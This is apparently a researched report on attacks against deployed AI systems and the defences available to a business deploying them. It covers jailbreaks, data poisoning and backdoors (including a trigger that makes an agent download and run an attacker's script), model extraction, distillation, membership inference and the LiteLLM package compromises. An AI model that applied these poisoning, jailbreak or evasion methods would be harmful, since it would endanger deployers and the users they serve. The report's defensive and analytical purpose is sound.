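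Hardened models make more mistakes for honest users even when nobody attacks. On 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best ordinary model makes 50 mistakes and the most robust one makes 640. Part of this difference comes from the models' designs rather than from adversarial training. When Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary models of the same design, the hardened ones were still less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

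If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model fails on every attacked image and all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces the total harm only when more than about 7% of incoming images are attacks. Few businesses are attacked that often. The threshold is lower when a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as with a missed virus or a large fraudulent payment, so the defence makes more sense in a security product than in a photo album.

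### Road signs, malware and card fraud

Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to steer into oncoming lanes and misread stop signs as speed limit signs. Cars on sale have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands, using printed patches to stop the cars from recognising signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, two worked every time and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

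One likely reason is that the car's software, outside the image model, keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has driven past it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker must fool the model every time it could detect the sign. If the patch works 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent chances, the attack succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. A fake sign that works 10% of the time would succeed in 88% of cases over the same 20 chances. Real chances are not independent, because successive camera frames look alike, but Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their own models of the system. When they took the memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model's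 parameters.

To evade a malware detector, an attacker can change a file as much as necessary, provided it still runs and does its damage. Windows programs, for instance, list the system functions they may call, and adding unused entries does not interfere with the malicious code. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) reports that 20 added entries cut the share of malware that a research detector caught from 87.5% to 30%. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, the changes reduced the number of engines flagging a file by an average of 54.5%.

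Commercial antivirus products vary widely in how well they detect disguised malware. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, used five automatic tools to disguise tens of thousands of malicious files. In one collection, a widely used research classifier missed 98.35% of the files it had caught before the changes. Most of ten leading antivirus products resisted, but some of the roughly 70 engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. The results are only a rough guide to what a company's own antivirus would miss, because the engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the versions that customers buy, and Košťál and Jureček did not check that the disguised files still worked.

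They also report that attacks can transfer poorly, with one older tool evading the research classifier 53.84% of the time but commercial products only 2.31% of the time. A tool that practises against the actual target can do far better, and it does not need the detector's scores. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program that received only the verdict, malicious or harmless. It learned which changes to make and when to spend a query, and it evaded seven Android detectors 78.8% of the time on average. Withholding scores is therefore weak protection for a malware detector, and so is limiting queries if the attacker needs few of them. The program can also help defenders, because detectors trained on its output resisted other attacks better than those trained on the output of earlier tools.

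There is less evidence on fraud detection. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that slightly altered card transactions misled detection models, including models the attacker had not seen, in tests on real transaction data. A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but cannot change the cardholder's history, so a test that allows any change will exaggerate the danger. According to *FraudBench* (2026), discarding the impossible transactions afterwards does not fix this, because a real attacker would search among the possible ones from the start. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure, because if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

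A bank that trains its own fraud model can apply adversarial training itself, but the furniture shop rents its photo checker and must rely on the provider for that. The shop can still add protection to the surrounding software, much as the car makers did. For example, it could also require a courier's damage report, or a second photo from an angle it chooses, so that fooling the model once is not enough to get a refund.

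### Jailbreaks

Developers teach models to refuse largely through examples, so a user who wants to jailbreak a model looks for a wording or situation that the examples did not cover. This resembles the search for an adversarial example, but it has no limit like ε and no clear test of success. An altered photo of an intact sofa still shows an intact sofa, so the correct label is clear. With a jailbreak, people can disagree about whether the request was harmful and whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problem, on which progress was already slow. Recent measurements of the effort needed to jailbreak models do not support a claim as strong as the paper's title.

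The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how long its experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, meaning single approaches that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. They needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later, but they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. A rise from minutes to hours excludes many casual users, but a determined group can spend a day on the work, especially if it can then share the result.

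Much of this protection comes from classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the shop would have about 11 more refusals a day among 3,000 emails. Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

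Providers are best placed to use these defences, because they can train the model and screen traffic from all their customers. The shop can add a filter that rejects requests unrelated to furniture. This is cheap and also stops people from using the assistant as a general-purpose chatbot at the shop's expense, though it will turn away the occasional customer with an unusual question. The two companies also have different stakes. If a stranger gets dangerous instructions from the shop's assistant, most of the possible harm falls on third parties, and the shop may suffer little more than embarrassment.

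### Membership inference

Membership inference attacks test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, proof that a person's record was in the data would reveal that the person has HIV. The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record and compares this with the result expected from a model trained without it. The strongest attacks estimate that expected result by training many comparison models, which takes a lot of computation.

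Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly identifies as members. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the clinic's data.

| Attack | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members found | People wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are right |
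|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 50% | 10% | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| Selective | 5% | 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The selective attack finds 50 patients, a tenth as many as the other attack, but it is much more dangerous for them. An average over everyone would hide this, so researchers report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

The attack is usually weak against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. In realistic conditions, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that sees each text once among billions is unlikely to fit it closely. The furniture shop would create a greater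 risk if it further trained a model on several passes through a few thousand customer emails.

Differential privacy limits the attack by mathematical proof. During training, the developer caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. As a result, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of eᵇ, apart from a tiny allowance d. The number b is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. Whatever method the attacker uses,

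true-positive rate ≤ eᵇ × false-positive rate + d

With b = 2, the factor is about 7.4. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can then identify at most about 0.74% of the members.

The noise makes the model worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained from the start with a privacy budget of 2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens rather than people, so someone whose details appear in many passages gets weaker protection. Whoever trains the model has to apply the defence, whether that is the provider of a rented model or the shop doing further training itself. A simpler option for the shop is to keep customer records out of training, so the model cannot memorise and leak them, and let the assistant look them up in the order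 database with limited permissions.

### Memorised text

An attacker can sometimes extract the training text itself by giving a language model the opening of a passage and asking for the rest. If the passage occurs many times in the training data, the model's best prediction is often an exact copy.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract memorised books from commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, almost word for word and without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% of the book after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and stopped continuing the text after 4%. The results show that a model can still have memorised a text it refuses to reproduce. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages do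 not describe the systems a deployer would rent today.

A bestselling novel is close to the worst case, since copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. The result is weak evidence of whether a stranger could recover one customer's complaint from a model trained on it once. If a company trained a model on its own documents, text repeated in thousands of them, such as a confidential contract template, would be more at risk.

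Providers can remove duplicates from the training data, which takes fairly little compute and often improves the model, and they can block answers that reproduce long passages from protected works. Such a filter needs a list of what to protect, and it blocks legitimate quotation too. A deployer can run a similar filter for its own secrets, such as the system prompt, and for data in recognizable formats, such as card numbers. Keeping passwords and other secrets out of the prompt is safer, because the filter may miss a translated or reworded copy.

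### Copying a model from its scores

Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. A linear model's parameters can be found with school algebra. If the shop's photo checker were linear and displayed its exact score, each photo would give the attacker one equation in 3,001 unknowns, the 3,000 weights and the constant. After 3,001 suitable photos, the attacker could solve for every unknown and then design adversarial photos without sending the shop any more suspicious queries.

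Large language models are far too complicated to copy completely in this way, but their scores can still reveal part of their structure. Before choosing a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the width is 2,048, the final layer produces all 50,000 scores by combining only 2,048 numbers. An attacker who collects the lists of scores from 3,000 prompts can find the width by counting how many lists are independent. In this example, 2,048 would be independent and the rest would be combinations of them.

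In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary queries to extract part of commercial models. The provider's interface showed only a few top token scores at a time, but customers could raise the scores of chosen tokens, which let the team reconstruct the complete lists. For less than $20, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical transformation, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them. The attack did not reveal any earlier layers, so its results were not enough to run a copy of the model.

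The defence was to withhold scores or stop customers from combining them with adjustments. Withholding scores deprives some deployers of a useful signal, such as a company that uses them to decide which answers need a human check. The shop can withhold scores from its own customers with almost no downside by having the photo checker report only whether it has accepted the claim. The malware results show that this will slow an attacker but may not stop one.

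### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

Distillation copies what a model can do without recovering its parameters. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, keeps the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Providers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

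In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, while Google described an attack with 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so per-account limits do little against an attacker who can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes one campaign to the Chinese developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

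The White House made a general accusation against foreign developers in April. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies by name. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) sets out the allegations:

| Company | What the agencies allege | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Since late 2024 |
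| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, attempted prompt injection against Claude Code | No date given |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

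According to the agencies, the companies spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs, saying it left out the cost of distilled data. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not claim the government directed them.

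China's foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li also write in the state-run Global Times that the advisory offered no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

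The agencies' account is specific about models and dates, but outsiders cannot check it without the providers' logs, and the providers have a commercial interest in the outcome. In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents gave the account some support. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that the review found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't prove each allegation against each company or show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

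A deployer that only rents a model loses little directly when somebody copies it, but it may face a different risk if it switches to the copy. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that distillation can strip away a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The furniture shop would need to test a cheaper model's resistance to jailbreaks and injections itself, even if the model's ordinary answers matched the original's.

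Providers can defend against copying by checking customers' identities, limiting their queries, hiding the model's reasoning and sharing information about suspicious accounts, but these measures make access slower or less useful for honest customers. The US agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. If a provider with 100,000 business customers wrongly suspected 0.1% of them, 100 companies would be running their services on a deliberately weakened model. A deployer can check for this by regularly sending the model a fixed set of questions with known answers, although a subtle enough change could escape that test.

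## Poisoned training data and compromised components

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from. It changes the model before the furniture shop uses it, which an attacker who can only send queries cannot do. Attackers can also tamper with the model file or with the ordinary software packages around it. The largest attacks of 2026 on AI users' software went through such packages.

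### How poison changes a model

Each step of a language model's training adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real next token of a passage more likely:

θ ← θ − η∇J(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss and η for a small step size. ∇J points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. The software does the same with any text it receives, true or false.

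Suppose the shop trains a model further on old customer emails, and somebody has slipped in 50 that answer complaints about late deliveries by offering a full refund. Each one moves the model's parameters towards offering refunds, but genuine emails about late deliveries move them back. If the poisoned emails outweigh the genuine ones, the shop will probably notice that its assistant offers a refund to everyone whose delivery is late.

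A backdoor gets around both obstacles. The attacker puts a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, into every poisoned example and pairs it with the behaviour they want. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model a different response to it. The shop's tests don't contain it either, so the model could answer 10,000 ordinary customer questions as well as an unpoisoned model and still carry the backdoor.

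### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made attacks on large models seem impractical, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a huge amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including three repeats of each setting and extra runs that varied the amount of clean data.

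Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure. They measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

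The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. This is probably because extra clean text without the trigger does little to undo the poisoning, and because larger models need fewer examples to learn.

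Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor they had planted to switch a model's output from English to German.

### A backdoor that runs commands

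A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal passwords one week and delete files the next. The team poisoned 0.1% of the data for the first stage of training, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data.

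They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
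|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

The most effective poisoned documents were written in plain prose. One, written as a note on a routine software change, mentioned that a certain file path now calls for the command. With documents like this, the file-path backdoor reached 92.7% in the largest model, while imitation conversations between a user and an agent reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but not something the model has learned as a fact. Prose is also harder to filter because it lacks the formatting that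 makes a fake conversation stand out.

These rates required far more than 250 documents. At the average length the team used, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this comes from a single training run, and the team did not try the file-path trigger with so few poisoned documents. The 250-document result therefore doesn't establish that an attacker could plant a backdoor that reliably runs commands with a similar number of documents.

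### Poison from the web

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would get that far. They multiplied three measured shares:

0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that pass the filters) ≈ 0.0013

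About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 comments, which automated posting tools could handle. Placing the 500,000 documents in the command-running experiment would mean trying nearly 400 million pages. Adverts don't work, because the usual crawlers save a page before its adverts load.

Even the figure of 190,000 may be too low. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study were roughly 30 times as long, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Graf's team also swapped its text into saved copies of pages instead of posting it, so it didn't test live sites' spam protection.

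Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more at risk. The command-running backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, and found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. At the highest dose, the shift in preference remaining after fine-tuning was 7.4 percentage points in their smallest model and 2.6 in their largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The brand preference had no trigger, so ordinary conversations in the fine-tuning data may have overwritten it more easily. Both experiments used models far smaller than those companies rent today.

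One case outside the laboratory involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

### Poison closer to the deployer

Fine-tuning uses much less data than the first stage of training, and the deployer often chooses that data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model through fine-tuning. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Adding clean data helped the attacker, because the backdoor stayed hidden only if the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones.

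A single customer of the furniture shop would struggle to get 1,000 poisoned emails into a training set of a few thousand. A contractor who prepares the set, or a stranger who publishes a free collection of customer-service conversations, could do it easily. The threshold will differ for other models and behaviours. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

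Attackers can also poison a model through feedback. If the shop retrains its assistant on replies that customers rated highly, a group of accounts can praise bad replies until the training favours them. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that planted backdoors through human ratings, and others that used an agent's memory or document store. A poisoned document doesn't change the model, but it can carry hidden instructions, like the emails in the prompt injection attacks, or a false fact, such as a returns period of 300 days. The shop can delete a false document in minutes, whereas the provider may have to retrain a model to remove poison from it.

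### Model files, packages, plug-ins and tokens

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Developers have long shared models in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data. An attacker can add an instruction to run any command. A plug-in for an agent can cause similar harm if it includes scripts, because they run with whatever permissions the agent's software gives them.

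Packages are ready-made code that developers download from public collections such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). An attacker who gains publishing access to a popular package can release a new version that puts harmful code on the computers of everyone who installs it. Attackers also steal connection tokens, long strings of characters that let one service log in to another without a password. Anyone who has a copy of a token can log in too, usually without the extra checks that a person would face.

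### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, developers have downloaded it more than 480 million times. It is an attractive target because the computers that run it usually hold keys to several paid AI services.

The attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, attackers replaced releases of Trivy with a version that stole credentials, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts. LiteLLM's build system installed the newest Trivy every time it ran and did not verify the file. LiteLLM believes this is how the attackers got the credentials to publish its package.

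They uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI on 24 March. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. A developer noticed because of a mistake in the malware. In one version, a file ran each time Python started and then started Python again, until the developer's computer ran out of memory. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

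Researchers linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes how the group used credentials stolen through one developer tool to poison the next and steal more. Australian police arrested two alleged members in August. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts the wider campaign's victims at more than 1,000 organisations.

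### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* explained that the new process ran security scans in isolation, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and signed the packaged server images. Attackers breached the new process seven months later.

On 27 May, a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company quickly removed the file but never cancelled the key. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that on 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token that agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and nobody had limited what it could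 do. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker redirected the release system to a copy of the code under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", then used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it.

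The malicious version appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One company's systems may download a package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by late October. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals who take over such accounts run models at the owner's expense.

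The attack was detected minutes after the release, but by then the attacker had been inside for 11 days and the key had been usable for nearly five months. A deployer had no practical way to see any of this. Martin reports that LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key the computer could reach. For the furniture shop, that would include the keys to its model account, order database and mail server.

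### Defences against compromised packages

The shop can protect itself with fairly little effort by pinning versions, which means telling its software to install one exact version of each package and reject any file whose fingerprint differs. In March, people who used LiteLLM's official server image were safe because the image pinned its components. If the shop instead installed the newest version once a day at a random time, it would have had a 2.8% chance of installing the March malware (40 minutes out of 1,440) and about a 7% chance of installing the October malware. A company whose systems did this every hour would have had a 67% chance in March and would certainly have installed the malware in October.

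Pinning also delays security fixes, so the shop still has to update. Waiting a few days before adopting a routine release would have avoided both attacks. This works partly because others install or examine new versions sooner. If everyone waited, an attack that only shows up in use would take longer to discover.

Signatures let a buyer check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Checking that each release came from LiteLLM's official build system could have exposed the March versions, because the attackers bypassed that system. The malicious October version would have passed the same check because, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. A provenance record, which lists where a component's code or data came from, might have revealed the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", but only if it covered the source code and somebody compared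 it with the expected name.

A component inventory lists every package and version in a system, including those that other packages bring in. It lets a company quickly find out whether it has a compromised version and needs to change its keys, though it doesn't block the attack itself. That speed matters when thieves start testing stolen credentials within hours. An inventory can also reveal packages that a company doesn't need. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the French AI company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package.

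### Defences against poisoned models

Safe file formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. Safetensors, a common alternative to pickle, stores only the model's numbers and a description of them. It does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in those numbers. Signing a model does not help either if the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned data, because the backdoored model will have a valid signature.

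Providers can filter training data, but an attacker can compensate by placing more poison. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to survive and a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker must place 25,000. Filters that judge general quality may miss the poison entirely. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference in how often their adversarial comments and ordinary comments passed such filters. They suggest removing comments before training or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, though this would also discard useful discussion.

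Backdoor scanning means searching a finished model for hidden behaviour. Analysts who don't know the trigger can test possible ones, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Analysts who have the model's parameters can look for suspicious internal patterns instead. Banerjee and Aarne consider both approaches significantly underdeveloped, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

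Hu and colleagues see more promise in checking an agent's actions before they run, because a backdoor that runs commands must eventually produce one. The deployer can check actions without finding the backdoor's trigger. As with prompt injection, limiting the assistant's permissions would block a request to download a script but not a £50 refund, because issuing refunds is part of its job.

### Checks that need the provider

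How much a deployer can check depends largely on whether it rents a model or downloads one to run on its own computers.

| Question | Rented model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the developer released? | Only the provider can check | The deployer can check a signature or fingerprint |
| Can the file run code when loaded? | Only the provider can check | The deployer can check the format |
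| What was in the training data? | Only the provider may know | Only the developer may know, unless it published the data |
| Do the parameters contain a backdoor? | Only the provider can examine them | The deployer can scan, with unreliable results |
| Which packages run around the model? | The deployer sees only its own | The deployer can list them all |
| What can the model's output set off? | The deployer controls its own tools | The deployer controls its own tools |

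The shop can ask a provider where its training data came from, how it filtered the data, whether it scanned for backdoors and how soon it would report a compromised component. The shop cannot verify the answers by questioning the model, and a small customer has little power to demand documents unless a contract or a law entitles it to them. Even a cooperative provider may not know who wrote everything in its training data. If the data includes billions of web pages, the provider's records may show which site a page came from but not who wrote the comments on it.

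## How attacks and vulnerabilities are reported and counted

A deployer that rents a model depends on others to find and report the model's flaws. Ordinary software has a well-established process for this. If a researcher discovers that the furniture shop's mail server lets strangers read its messages, they look up the disclosure policy of the company that makes the server. The policy lists the products outsiders may test and gives an address for reports. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports.

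The vendor's staff then triage the report by reproducing the flaw, judging its severity and deciding whether to fix it. An accepted flaw normally receives a CVE number, an identifier in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The vendor publishes a fix with a notice that cites the number, and the shop checks its component inventory for the affected version.

CVE numbers make it possible to count flaws, because everyone who writes about a flaw can refer to the same entry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses CVE numbers in its public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. US agencies must fix the listed vulnerabilities by set deadlines.

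### Where AI flaws drop out

Many reports of AI flaws do not get past triage because a model's output varies between runs. If an injection works 5% of the time and the runs are independent, a triager who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.95¹⁰), and would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. For the same reason, ten clean runs after a repair are poor evidence that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

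A vendor may reproduce a reported behaviour and decide that it is not a flaw. For example, a model that writes an insulting poem on request is following instructions, as it was designed to do. Even if the vendor agrees that the behaviour is a flaw, it may have no patch and only be able to make the behaviour rarer through further training.

Sometimes the vendor fixes the flaw and deployers have nothing to install. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before customers heard about it, though the flaw did get a CVE number. If a provider retrains a rented model without telling deployers, they may have no reason to check whether anyone exploited the old version.

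These gaps carry over into CISA's official list of exploited flaws, which includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A jailbreak with no number and no patch cannot qualify, however many people use it. AI software can still be listed for ordinary bugs. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Counting the AI products on the list therefore gives some idea of attacks on the software around models, but misses most attacks on the models themselves.

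### What AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, took the vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug-bounty platforms, the web and the vendors' own sites for policies, then categorized every passage about AI. They used archived copies to trace how the policies have changed since 2018.

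Researchers found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the vendors they studied, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy without rewards, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that develop foundation models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. Among vendors of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% lacked one.

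The policies that mentioned AI were fairly consistent about flaws with a conventional security effect, such as access to another customer's data. They differed much more about the content of a model's output. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of the main types of issue.

| Type of flaw | Ruled in | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassed authorisation | 8 | 0 |
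| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

The study's counts are small. Its 27% figure for jailbreaks represents 3 of 11 mentions, so it does not show that 27% of AI vendors accept jailbreak reports. Most vendors have not taken a public position. Some may accept AI flaws under their general terms. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did so when it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes or vendors' internal testing.

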